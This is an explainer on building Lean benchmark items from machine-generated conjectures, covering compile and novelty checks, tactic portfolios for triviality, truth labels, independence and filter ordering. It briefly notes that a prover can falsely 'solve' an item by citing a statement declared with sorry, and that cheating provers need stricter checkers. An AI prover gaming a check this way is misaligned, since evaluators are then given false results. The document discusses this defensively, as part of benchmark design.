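# Filtering machine-generated Lean conjectures for truth, nontriviality and difficulty

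## What a generated Lean statement is and how it can fail as a test item

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people and programs write mathematical statements and proofs, and a computer checks the proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, collects formal definitions and theorems from across mathematics. Language models can now produce new Lean statements in bulk, as can rule-based programs. A generated conjecture is a Lean statement that a machine wrote without a proof and whose truth was unknown at the time. Such conjectures could serve as test items for provers, which are AI systems that try to write a Lean proof of a given statement.

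Most raw generated statements are unfit to be test items. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 12,289 statements in the style of 40 Mathlib files. Only 3,776 (31%) passed three basic filters, and an unknown number of those are false.

### One statement, and what the kernel certifies

Here is a short Lean theorem without its proof:

```lean
theorem odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
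  sorry
```

The name is `odd_sq`. The brackets introduce a natural number `n` and a hypothesis `h` that `n` is odd. The conclusion, after the colon, is that 8 divides n² − 1. The statement is true because if n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and one of k and k + 1 is even.

The proof belongs after `:= by`, where this file has only `sorry`. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* page describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning, so a generator can test whether a statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which Lean's documentation warns can prove anything. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that `sorry` adds the unproved statement to the environment as if it were a known fact, so a prover can "solve" the item by citing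 the statement itself. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which declares a statement without making it available for citation.

A real proof replaces `sorry` with tactics, commands that build part or all of a proof automatically. The tactics produce a proof object, which a small trusted program called the kernel accepts or rejects. An accidental bug in a tactic therefore does little harm, since the kernel rejects the faulty proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a finished proof depends on. Three are standard: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice). If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof has a gap somewhere.

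Acceptance by the kernel certifies that this proof establishes this formal statement from these axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and Lean answers only the first. It also has no view on whether the statement was worth proving: 2 + 2 = 4 passes the same check as a research result. (Provers that try to cheat call for stricter proof checkers than the everyday one.)

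### Why evaluators want such items

Lean statements can be generated in very large numbers at low cost. Onda and colleagues got an average of about 103 new statements per seed file. They put Mathlib at roughly 6,000 files, so the same yield across the library would give some 620,000 statements. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) spent about $200 on 4,028 machine-invented lemmas that compiled and passed a simple triviality test, or about five cents per lemma.

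Grading needs no human judgement, because the kernel accepts or rejects a full proof. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand either, which matters more as provers improve. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind-hosted collection of mathematical problems posed by people and written in Lean, reports that solutions to older tests leak into training data and that provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems that was once a standard test. Unproved statements avoid the leakage problem because they have no known solutions.

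Lean also handles false conjectures better than most alternatives, because the solver can submit a proof of the negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) compares Lean with tests in which a custom program checks a candidate answer, such as a graph or a polynomial with some property. If no such object exists, nobody can pass. An estimated 10–40% of the problems in one such test, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, are unsolvable.

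### Invented statements and translated ones

Much of the best evidence on Lean test sets concerns conjectures that people posed and a machine or another person then translated into Lean. Adamczewski's 492 items, for example, are conjectures that contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences proposed and an AI agent translated. The statements of Onda and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues have no human original. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) describes another way to invent statements. Its program proposes conjectures about graphs, tests them against known theorems and stored graphs, adds any counterexample to the stored graphs, and exports the remaining conjectures to Lean.

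Misformalization occurs when the Lean translation of a conjecture doesn't capture its intended meaning. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than the original claim.

Faithfulness is a requirement only for a statement that translates an existing one, and an invented conjecture does not. If a machine had invented those same 100 statements, the seven with shifted meanings would be ordinary items. The four unprovable ones would still be a problem, and so would any that had become too easy. Some cases are less clear, because a generator may start from an informal idea and produce a statement that does not match it. Liu and colleagues used a model to repair statements that did not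 compile, and they concede that compiling does not show that a repair kept the original intent. Such a mismatch does not matter for testing a prover, which depends only on the formal text.

Nobody vouches for a machine-generated statement, whereas a human conjecture usually comes from someone who had some reason to believe it and care about it. Error rates measured on human conjectures are therefore weak evidence about error rates on generated statements, and vice versa.

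### Five ways to be a bad item

**It does not compile.** The following line asks whether 8 divides a proposition, which is meaningless, and Lean rejects it.

```lean
theorem bad_type (n : ℕ) : 8 ∣ Odd n := by sorry
```

In practice, models more often use definitions or lemmas that do not exist. Onda and colleagues lost 1,339 of their 12,289 statements (11%) at this step, even though their rule-based program supplied the imports and surrounding context and the model wrote only the theorem.

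**It is already in Mathlib.** An open set equals its own interior, and Mathlib has that fact under the name `IsOpen.interior_eq`:

```lean
theorem new_theorem {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] {s : Set X} :
    IsOpen s → interior s = s := by exact?
```

If a generated statement duplicates an existing theorem, proving it may show only that a prover can look things up. Onda and colleagues checked for duplicates with the tactic `exact?`, which searches for an existing theorem that closes the goal. They compared each statement with Mathlib and with their own earlier output. This filter removed by far the most statements, leaving 4,130 of the 10,950 that compiled.

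**It is trivial**, meaning that one of a fixed set of automatic tactics closes it within a fixed time limit.

```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := by norm_num
```

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives several more examples of trivial statements. The tactic `decide`, which evaluates a claim by computation, proves 2 + 2 = 4, and the general search tactic `aesop` proves that a sum of four even numbers is even. `aesop` also proved a theorem about even numbers that a language model had written when asked for something original. Some trivial statements have no content. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which studied machine translations of graduate algebra problems, found statements that Lean accepts but whose conclusions are just `True` or "there exists an x such that `True`".

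**It is vacuous**: its hypotheses can never all hold, so the conclusion follows from a contradiction.

```lean
theorem empty_case (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by omega
```

Here `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, can finish the proof from the two hypotheses alone, whatever the theorem claims, so the item is trivial as well as vacuous. Contradictions in real items are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a translated olympiad problem about a repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But every word repeats with period 0, so the assumption is impossible and the theorem is vacuous. Checking what a statement means does not reliably catch such errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that passed a check that translated the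 Lean back into ordinary mathematics. Only a review of the proof revealed that the formula's hypotheses contradicted each other.

**It is false.** Dropping the hypothesis from the first example is enough:

```lean
theorem every_sq (n : ℕ) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry
```

At n = 2 this would require 8 to divide 3. If the task accepts only proofs, no prover can solve a false item, so including one lowers every prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 defective, unprovable statements from tests built on human problems, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. If the task also accepts disproofs, a false statement can still be a valid item, but `every_sq` can be refuted in one line, so it is about as informative as n + 0 = n.

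### Proved, refuted, unresolved

A test builder can record only which proofs have been found for an item. An item is *proved* when someone has a checked proof of it, *refuted* when someone has a checked proof of its negation, and *unresolved* when no one has either. If Lean's axioms are consistent, no item can be both proved and refuted.

The negation has to cover the whole statement, hypotheses included. For `every_sq` it looks like this:

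```lean
theorem every_sq_neg : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2
  norm_num at h2
```

For `odd_sq` the negation would be `¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Odd n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1`, meaning that 8 does not divide n² − 1 for some odd n. Keeping the hypotheses and negating only the conclusion would give the much stronger claim that this holds for every odd n. It would also let a vacuous item count as both proved and refuted. In `empty_case`, the hypotheses `n < 3` and `5 < n` contradict each other, so one can prove from them both that 8 divides n² − 1 and that it does not.

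An unresolved item may be true and hard, or false with a counterexample that nobody has found, and a failed search doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues ran seven models on their 4,028 invented lemmas, and together the models proved 37%. Human experts, using the library and AI assistance, then tried 138 of the unproved lemmas and proved 107 (78%). Most of the rest lacked a necessary hypothesis. The models' typical failure in that set was therefore on a true statement. By contrast, among the 20 defective items of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, every statement that went unproved was unprovable. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory with AI agents, reports three wrong statements on which the agents kept returning `sorry` and proposing ever larger rewrites of the proof until a human built counterexamples.

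A statement is somewhat more likely to be false if a prover has failed to prove it. Suppose that 85 of 100 generated statements are true and that a prover proves 40 of them. Of the 60 that remain, 45 are true and 15 are false, so the share of false statements rises from 15% to 25%. The size of the increase depends on the prover's strength and the generator's error rate, and a builder usually knows neither well.

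The label also goes out of date quickly. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of the 492 translated conjectures in *OEIS Open*. Adamczewski later ran a general-purpose language model with simple tools on the same statements and resolved 147, including at least 103 that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to resolve.

### Statements that Lean can never settle

Some items may never be resolved because they are independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither the statement nor its negation can be proved from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that such statements exist for any consistent system, such as Lean, that has a computable list of axioms and includes basic arithmetic.

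The best-known example of independence is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. It fits on one line of Lean, `Cardinal.continuum = Cardinal.aleph 1`, so a generator working from Mathlib's files on infinite cardinals could easily write it. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) uses Lean to check the proof that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. This result does not directly establish independence from Lean's axioms, which are stronger than ZFC.

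ZFC∞ is ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Earlier work had shown that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC∞ is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that the two also prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The continuum hypothesis falls outside that language because it is about sets of real numbers.

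Their theorem does yield an independent statement about whole numbers, namely "no number encodes a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC∞". If ZFC∞ is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove this statement, so Lean cannot either. Lean could prove the negation only if ZFC∞ proved a false statement of arithmetic.

That sentence has the form "for every n, P(n)", where a computer can check P(n) for any given n. If a statement of this form is false, it has a counterexample, which Lean can in principle verify by calculation. Independent statements of this form are therefore always true. Independent statements are not guaranteed to be true when their quantifiers alternate, as they do in the twin prime conjecture (for every number, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two).

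Adamczewski mentions independence as a caveat that applies in principle, which seems fair for short claims about integers. Independence is a more serious concern for claims about arbitrary infinite cardinals or arbitrary sets of real numbers. It is not recorded as a separate state, because a proof of independence is a theorem about the axioms, and the kernel cannot accept it as a proof of the item or of its negation. An independent item therefore stays "unresolved", along with items that a later prover may settle.

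## Choosing a generator and the order of the filters

The choice of generator comes first, because it decides which defects are common in the raw statements and so which filters do most of the work. Language-model generators for Lean mostly vary existing theorems, look for lemmas that Mathlib lacks, or alternate between posing conjectures and proving them. (Graph-theory programs such as *AutoGraphForge* try to refute their conjectures before Lean is involved, and some generators accept a target difficulty.)

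### Varying the theorems of a Mathlib file

Onda and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 model one Mathlib file at a time and prompt it for theorems similar but not identical to those in the file, "as many as possible". Without that last phrase, the model wrote only one statement from a file with a single theorem about commutators, and it did not compile. With the phrase, the pipeline produced 412 statements from the same file. Of these, 392 compiled, and 108 were valid statements that `aesop` could not prove.

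Each statement then goes through three filters: compilation, the `exact?` novelty check and `aesop`. Statements that compile and pass the novelty check form a new file, which seeds the next round. The process stops when a round adds nothing new, or after 15 rounds. Of the 40 seed files, 25 reached the 15-round limit while still yielding new statements, so a longer run would have produced more.

| Filter | Statements entering | Removed | Share removed |
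|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 12,289 | 1,339 | 10.9% |
| `exact?` | 10,950 | 6,820 | 62.3% |
| `aesop` | 4,130 | 354 | 8.6% |
| Remaining | 3,776 | | |

The novelty check removed 19 times as many statements as `aesop` did. The published counts do not split its 6,820 rejections into duplicates of Mathlib and repeats of the model's own earlier output. `aesop` ran only on the statements that `exact?` had left, so its 8.6% is not the share of trivial statements in the raw output. It might also have closed many of the 6,820.

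None of the three filters tests whether a statement is true, so they left open how many of the 3,776 survivors are true. In a smaller experiment, Onda and colleagues ran the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B 128 times on each of 192 conjectures about interiors and closures of sets, which were not selected by hand. It proved 47. After they trained the prover on these same conjectures, the share of successful attempts rose from 9% to 22%, but the number of conjectures proved rose only to 50. Each of the other 142 is either false or too hard for this small prover. The experiment didn't show which, because it included no attempts at disproof.

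Varying theorems works less well in a library that models have learned less about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*PhysProver*, 2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to generate ten conjectures from each of 2,933 lemmas in PhysLean, a Lean library for physics. Only 6,971 of the 29,330 results (24%) compiled, against 89% for Onda and colleagues, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially worse than Claude. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 2,608 statements that at least one of three small provers could prove. This ensures that every remaining statement is true, but it discards 63% of those that compiled, including any true ones that were too hard for the provers. That is reasonable for training data, which was their purpose, but it is a poor way to build a test for stronger systems.

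### Mining missing lemmas

Liu and colleagues look for what they call folklore lemmas, facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib may lack. Their pipeline, MathlibLemma, has four modules, and GPT-5.1 runs the first three.

1. *Discovery.* The model reads a whole Mathlib file and writes at least 100 lemmas that seem to be missing. The prompt rules out renamed versions of existing lemmas and anything that `simp`, `trivial` or `aesop` would prove.
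2. *Judge.* The model decides whether each statement is mathematically correct, ignoring errors of Lean syntax.
3. *Formalizer.* Lean checks the statement and the model repairs any errors, for up to ten rounds.
4. *Prover.* A model writes a proof and has up to two chances to repair it. A screen rejects proofs that contain placeholders such as `sorry` or introduce new axioms.

Before the proving stage, Liu and colleagues also removed every statement that `aesop` proved. Their counts below cover 109 seed files and are summed over three areas of mathematics.

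| Filter | Statements entering | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 9,148 | 2,998 | 32.8% |
| Compiles after repair | 6,150 | 1,833 | 29.8% |
| `aesop` | 4,317 | 289 | 6.7% |
| Remaining | 4,028 | | |

Seven models together then produced 1,506 checked proofs. Proving cost about $500 in fees, on top of the $200 for the earlier stages.

The judge is the most questionable filter here. Liu and colleagues audited 53 of the statements it had rejected and found that 46% were valid. If that rate holds for all 2,998 rejections, the judge discarded about 1,400 good lemmas. Models proved 37% of the final set. Liu and colleagues assume that 78% of the rest is provable, which was their human experts' success rate, and so estimate that about 86% of the set is provable. If the same 86% applies to everything the judge accepted, then roughly 73% of the raw proposals were sound, and the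 judge raised that share by some 13 percentage points by discarding a third of the proposals. That gain is too small to justify the loss if the task accepts disproofs, since false statements are then usable too. The judge also evaluates each statement before the formalizer repairs it, so its verdict may no longer apply if the repair adds or drops a hypothesis.

MathlibLemma has no library search and relies on the prompt and `aesop` to keep out duplicates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restatements of existing facts may remain. They tidied six of the proved lemmas and submitted them to Mathlib, which accepted three and rejected one as redundant. They did not pursue the other two. A prompt that asks for missing lemmas probably produces fewer duplicates than one that asks for variations, but nobody has measured this. Since `exact?` removed 62% for Onda and colleagues, it seems worth running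 on mined lemmas as well.

Missing hypotheses were the most common fault among the lemmas that the experts could not prove, and they are hard to prevent with a better prompt. Liu and colleagues told the model to list the necessary hypotheses before writing each statement. Of 160 statements, 123 compiled, and human reviewers found 117 of those provable, leaving six unresolved. The original prompt also produced 123 statements that compiled, with seven unresolved.

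### Looping between conjecturing and proving

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) describes a Conjecturing-Proving Loop. A model writes conjectures, and Lean checks that they compile and are new. A model makes up to 16 attempts to prove each one and receives Lean's error messages after every failure. The loop adds proved theorems to a library that both the conjecturing and proving models read in later rounds.

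They compared the loop with a simpler method in which the model writes each statement together with its proof. Both methods used o3 and had the same token budget in each of 20 runs. The simpler method produced more theorems, 328 per run against 106. But the loop found a harder target theorem, that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, in 5 of its 20 runs, and the simpler method never did. (A set is α-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.)

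The difference comes from the number of proof attempts each statement gets. Let *r* be the chance that one attempt proves a given statement. A method that writes statement and proof together keeps the statement with probability *r*, while a method that allows *N* separate attempts keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Suppose the model proposes easy statements with *r* = 0.9 and hard ones with *r* = 0.05 equally often. Writing statement and proof together yields 18 easy theorems for every hard one. With 16 separate attempts per statement, the ratio falls to about 1.8.

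Every statement in the loop's library has a proof, so a test builder who uses the library doesn't need to check for truth again. But the difficulty of the statements is limited by what the prover can prove. The loop drops any statement the prover can't prove in 16 attempts, including those most likely to challenge a stronger system. A test builder should save the dropped statements as unresolved items.

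An item's difficulty also depends on the library that accompanies it. When Kasaura and colleagues had the model prove all the loop's theorems again, it proved 99% of them when given the earlier theorems and 91% when given only the definitions. It proved the α-open theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with the library and in none of 80 without it. A test set built this way has to specify which earlier theorems the solver is given.

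Kasaura and colleagues asked o3 16 times to prove the same theorem in English, with the option of answering that it was false. o3 wrongly called it false every time. A model judge like the one in MathlibLemma could easily have rejected this theorem, the best one the loop found.

### Which filter to run first

If each filter evaluates one statement at a time and keeps or removes it without changing it, the order of the filters affects only how much work the filtering takes. The same statements survive in any order, because a survivor has to pass every filter. However, the compile check has to come before any tactic is run, and a filter that checks the exact text should run after the last repair. Order can also matter for a filter that compares each statement with earlier output, because it keeps the first of two near-duplicates.

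Filters that can be reordered should run in increasing order of compute per statement removed. This is *c* / (1 − *p*) for a filter that uses compute *c* per statement and lets through a share *p*. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves that this order minimizes expected compute when the filters are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing another.

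The proof compares two neighbouring filters, A and B. Running A first costs *c*_A + *p*_A *c*_B per statement, because B runs only on the statements that A passes. Running B first costs *c*_B + *p*_B *c*_A. The first sum is no larger than the second exactly when *c*_A / (1 − *p*_A) ≤ *c*_B / (1 − *p*_B). If two neighbours violate this inequality, swapping them saves money, and repeated swaps lead to the best order.

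The rates in this example are invented. The prover attempts each statement once, and the builder removes every proved statement as too easy.

| Filter | Seconds per statement | Share removed | Seconds per statement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact?` | 15 | 60% | 25 |
| `norm_num` | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Small prover | 120 | 70% | 171 |

The rule gives the order in the table. The next table compares this order with running the filter that uses the least compute first and with running the most selective filter first.

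| Order | Calculation | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| `exact?`, `norm_num`, prover | 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.32 × 120 | 57.4 |
| `norm_num`, `exact?`, prover (cheapest first) | 10 + 0.8 × 15 + 0.32 × 120 | 60.4 |
| Prover, `exact?`, `norm_num` (most selective first) | 120 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.12 × 10 | 125.7 |

For 10,000 statements, the best order takes about 159 hours of computing. Starting with the fastest filter adds 8 hours, and starting with the most selective adds 190. Paranjape and colleagues found a similar pattern in 500 simulated pipelines of 50 filters each. Sorting by computing time alone was always somewhat worse than the rule, while sorting by selectivity alone occasionally took extremely long. Running the slow prover last gives most of the benefit, and the exact order of the fast tactics matters much less.

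The choice of order should take into account each filter's average running time rather than its time limit, which can give the wrong order. *Beyond Correctness* describes a pipeline that tries six tactics before it searches the library, on the grounds that tactics are local and take little compute. The time limit is 30 seconds for `aesop` and 15 for `exact?`. Suppose every run used its full limit and `exact?` removed 62% of statements, as it did for Onda and colleagues. Running `exact?` and then `aesop` would take about 26 seconds per statement, while starting with `aesop` would take at least 30, however many statements it removed. But if `aesop` stopped after 5 seconds on average, it would be the better first filter as long as it closed more than 21% of the raw statements. Loading Mathlib can take longer than running the tactic, so it also helps to load it once and keep it in memory.

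### When filters overlap

The rule can fail when several filters tend to remove the same statements, as is common with Lean's tactics. For example, `norm_num` and `aesop` both call the simplifier `simp`, so a statement that one of them closes is more likely than average to be closed by the other. With only two filters, overlap does not affect the choice, because the compute needed for either order depends only on how much the first filter removes from the raw statements. With three or more, overlap can affect the choice greatly.

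*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an extreme case with ten filters that take equally long to run. Nine of them remove the same 51% of items, and the tenth removes the other 49%. The rule puts the tenth filter last because its removal rate is slightly lower, so almost half the items pass through eight filters that remove nothing before they reach it. The average item goes through 5.41 filters. If the tenth filter ran second, the average would be 1.49.

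Their remedy is to measure each filter on what the earlier ones have left. The builder picks the filter that removes the most conjectures per unit of computing time, measures the remaining filters on the survivors, picks the best of those, and repeats. Babu and colleagues prove that the resulting order never takes more than four times as long as the optimal one, and in their experiments it was usually optimal.

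A test builder with a handful of filters can compare every possible order, since five filters have only 120. The builder first runs every filter on a few hundred compiled statements drawn at random, continuing even after one filter has rejected a statement. From the recorded verdicts and times, the builder can then calculate how long each order would take, accounting for overlap in what the filters reject.

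This sample also preserves information that a pipeline normally loses by stopping at the first rejection. In *Beyond Correctness*, tactics closed 6 of 24 test theorems, so the pipeline never searched the library for those six, and its results don't show whether Mathlib contains them. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) uses the same three checks as Onda and colleagues but records all three results as labels on each candidate.

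Rates measured on one sample may not hold for the next batch. In MathlibLemma, `aesop` closed 4.1% of the compiled statements in basic areas such as real analysis, but 10.8% in abstract ones such as category theory. A generator that runs in rounds will probably repeat itself more as its earlier output grows, so the novelty check would reject a larger share over time. In *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule*, Alyoubi, Helmer and Wood (2015) study filters whose pass rates are known only as ranges. They choose the order that, in the worst case, needs the least extra processing compared with the best possible order, and they show that only the ends of each range need checking. For three filters, that means six orders and eight combinations of rates. Using the midpoint of each range is simpler, but in one of their examples, a search through company emails, it made the worst-case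 extra processing 44% higher.

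## Removing statements that automatic tactics close

A statement that one call to `simp` proves is almost useless for evaluating a strong prover. The triviality filter therefore runs a fixed portfolio of tactics on every statement and removes any that at least one tactic closes. The filter is easy to build, but which statements it removes depends on the choice of tactics, the time limit, the Lean version and the exact wording of each statement.

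### What each tactic can close

In these examples, `x` and `y` are integers, `p` and `q` are propositions, and `s`, `t` and `u` are sets. Arithmetic in `Fin 8` is modulo 8.

| Tactic | Method | A statement it closes |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | Evaluates a claim by computation | `∀ n : Fin 8, n * n ≠ 3` |
| `omega` | Linear arithmetic on whole numbers | `2 * x + 4 * y ≠ 5` |
| `simp` | Rewrites with lemmas that the library tags for this purpose | `(if True then x + 2 else 3) = x + 2` |
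| `norm_num` | Evaluates numerical expressions, with help from `simp` | `(2 : ℝ) / 3 < 5 / 7` |
| `tauto` | Propositional logic | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |
| `aesop` | Searches through a set of rules | `x ∈ s ∩ (t ∪ u) → x ∈ (s ∩ t) ∪ u` |
| `grind` | Combines equalities, known theorems, case splits and arithmetic | `a = b → f (f b) = f (f a)` |

`decide` needs a procedure that evaluates the claim to true or false, which mostly limits it to finite checks. In the example it squares all eight elements. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*, which covers Lean 4.37, explains that the goal cannot contain free variables and that `decide` reports when a claim evaluates to false. `decide` can get stuck on some recursive functions, which the newer `decide_cbv` handles. `native_decide` is faster, but it relies on Lean's compiler and adds an axiom to the proof. `bv_decide`, which passes claims about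 fixed-width binary numbers to an external solver, does the same. Either is good enough to flag an item as trivial, but to record the item as proved, a builder should get a proof that uses only the three standard axioms.

`omega` is incomplete even within linear arithmetic. For example, no integers satisfy both 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4. Eliminating x leaves 1 ≤ y ≤ 2. The first condition then forces x = 2 when y = 1 and x = 1 when y = 2, and both pairs violate the second condition. `omega` can't finish the proof because it lacks the steps needed after the elimination. The newer tactic `lia` is complete for this kind of problem and proves this example.

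`aesop` tries rules that library authors have registered and runs `simp` along the way. Some rules carry an estimated chance of success. In an example on the Lean community's *Automation* page, the rule that proves "p or q" by proving p has an estimate of 50%.

`grind` is the most important recent addition. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) says it was introduced in version 4.22, in August 2025. Several specialized solvers, including one for polynomial equations, add the facts they derive to a shared record. *The Lean Language Reference* shows `grind` proving in a single call that, in any commutative ring, if three elements add up to 3, their squares to 5 and their cubes to 7, then their fourth powers add up to 9.

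A judge who looked only at the statement's appearance would probably take this for a decent competition problem. Lean's developers did not design `grind` for goals that need thousands of case splits, such as large graph-colouring problems.

A portfolio for current Lean should contain at least the seven tactics in the table, plus `bv_decide` if the generator writes statements about binary numbers. `simp_all` is a useful stronger version of `simp` that also simplifies the hypotheses. Older portfolios may include `simp_arith`, which Lean has deprecated. `lia` and its polynomial counterpart `grobner` each run `grind` with only one solver switched on, so they are worth adding mainly for goals where the full `grind` times out.

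### Running the portfolio

For each generated conjecture, the builder does the following.

1. Write the statement and its negation as two closed theorems, with every variable and hypothesis inside the statement.
2. Run every tactic on both theorems as written.
3. Unfold the item's own definitions, introduce the variables and hypotheses, and run every tactic again.
4. Stop each run at a fixed limit on time and memory.
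5. Count a success only after the kernel has accepted the whole proof.
6. Log the tactic, the version of the statement, the running time and the outcome, with separate codes for "failed" and "ran out of time".

Step 3 matters because many tactics do not look inside a new definition. The Lean documentation gives the example of a function whose values are all even:

```lean
def AllEven (f : ℕ → ℕ) := ∀ n, f n % 2 = 0

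set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
example : ∀ f : ℕ → ℕ, AllEven f → AllEven (fun k => f (k + 1)) := by
  unfold AllEven
  intros
  simp_all
```

Without the `unfold` line, `intros` stops at the name `AllEven`, and the goal and the hypothesis concern two different functions. After unfolding, the hypothesis covers every input and the goal is one instance of it. Unfolding everything would be a mistake because `simp` and `aesop` rely on library lemmas stated in terms of Mathlib's own definitions. `decide` rejects goals with free variables, so the procedure tests the original closed form as well as the unfolded version.

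Running the portfolio on the negation catches only some of the false statements that are easy to refute. To refute "8 divides n² − 1 for every natural number n", a proof has to supply a counterexample such as n = 2. `decide` can't evaluate a claim about infinitely many numbers, and `simp` can at best restate the goal as "some n fails". A search over small values would find the counterexample at once, so the filter should run one alongside the tactics. `bv_decide` returns a counterexample when it fails, but the counterexample can be spurious if the goal contains functions the tactic does not interpret.

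The kernel check in step 5 guards against invalid proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a bug that made `grind` produce a proof the kernel rejected. A script that only waits for the tactic to report success would have counted that proof as valid.

*Beyond Correctness* describes a pipeline that limits `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` to 10 seconds each and `aesop` to 30, not counting the time to load Mathlib. Each goal therefore takes at most 80 seconds. The procedure above has four goals per item (the statement and its negation, each in two versions), so 10,000 items would take at most 3.2 million seconds, which is about 890 hours on one processor core or 14 hours on 64. The actual time should be much lower, because most tactics fail quickly when they do not apply.

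How much a tactic can do in a given number of seconds depends on the computer. Lean's own limit, `maxHeartbeats`, counts memory allocations instead, so it is a better basis for a published result, with a limit in seconds as a backstop. Until version 4.33, the kernel's recursion limit also depended on the computer, through the size of the physical stack, so a deeply nested proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. Memory needs its own cap. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes a test case that used more than 41 GB before a bug fix and ran in about a second afterwards.

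If a machine invented a statement that a tactic closes, the builder can discard it after noting whether the tactic merely exploited contradictory hypotheses. If the statement translates a conjecture that people consider open, an instant proof almost certainly means that the translation is wrong, and someone should read it. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied machine translations of answers to human-written problems. With a small translation model, Lean proved an answer for 28% of the problems, but a manual audit found only about 43% of those proofs faithful to the problem. The rest proved something irrelevant or an identity of the form X = X.

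### How wide to make the portfolio

Filtering with more tactics removes more statements that are worthless as tests. A prover may call any tactic in the library, so a statement that `grind` closes is easy even if the builder never tried that tactic. Onda and colleagues filtered with only `aesop`, in Lean 4.18, so some of their 3,776 remaining statements are probably trivial by current standards.

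The drawback is that general-purpose tactics change with almost every release, and de Moura counts 12 releases in 2025. Each of the following can change the result for the same statement.

- **The tactic improves.** In version 4.33, `lia` learned the definitions of minimum and maximum, so it now proves that min(a, b) ≤ max(a, b). In the same release, `decide` became able to evaluate sums written with the function `Fin.foldl`.
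- **The library gains annotations.** `grind` finds theorems through tags in the library. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Quick Start*, the standard library already has these tags and Mathlib will get them gradually. `grind` can therefore become stronger because someone tagged an old lemma, with no change to the tactic itself.
- **A tactic gets a shortcut.** `norm_num` now closes the claim that √2 is irrational, because Mathlib includes special support for it.

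The pipeline in *Beyond Correctness* switches `norm_num` off for statements about irrational numbers, so that a classical theorem about them does not count as trivial. This suits the paper's purpose of judging whether a theorem has mathematical content. Someone building test items should leave `norm_num` on, because a prover can use it too.

Updates can also make a tactic weaker. Version 4.33 changed a default that restricts how far tactics unfold definitions, and The Lean Language Reference warns that `simp` or `grind` may stop applying a lemma as a result. Version 4.34 changed the preprocessor of `bv_decide`. The tactic `bv_normalize`, which runs only that preprocessor, can now prove some goals it used to miss but fails on some it used to prove. A statement that tactics closed in an older version may therefore pass the filter in a newer one.

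For these reasons a test set has to pin its versions. The builder should publish the Lean version, the exact Mathlib commit, the imports, the options and the limits, and provers should work in the same environment. "Nontrivial" then means that no tactic in a given list closed the item within a given budget in that environment. When the test moves to a newer version, the builder should rerun the portfolio on the whole collection, including items removed earlier, and list every verdict that changed.

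I would not freeze the proof checker along with the tactics, because old kernels have known bugs.

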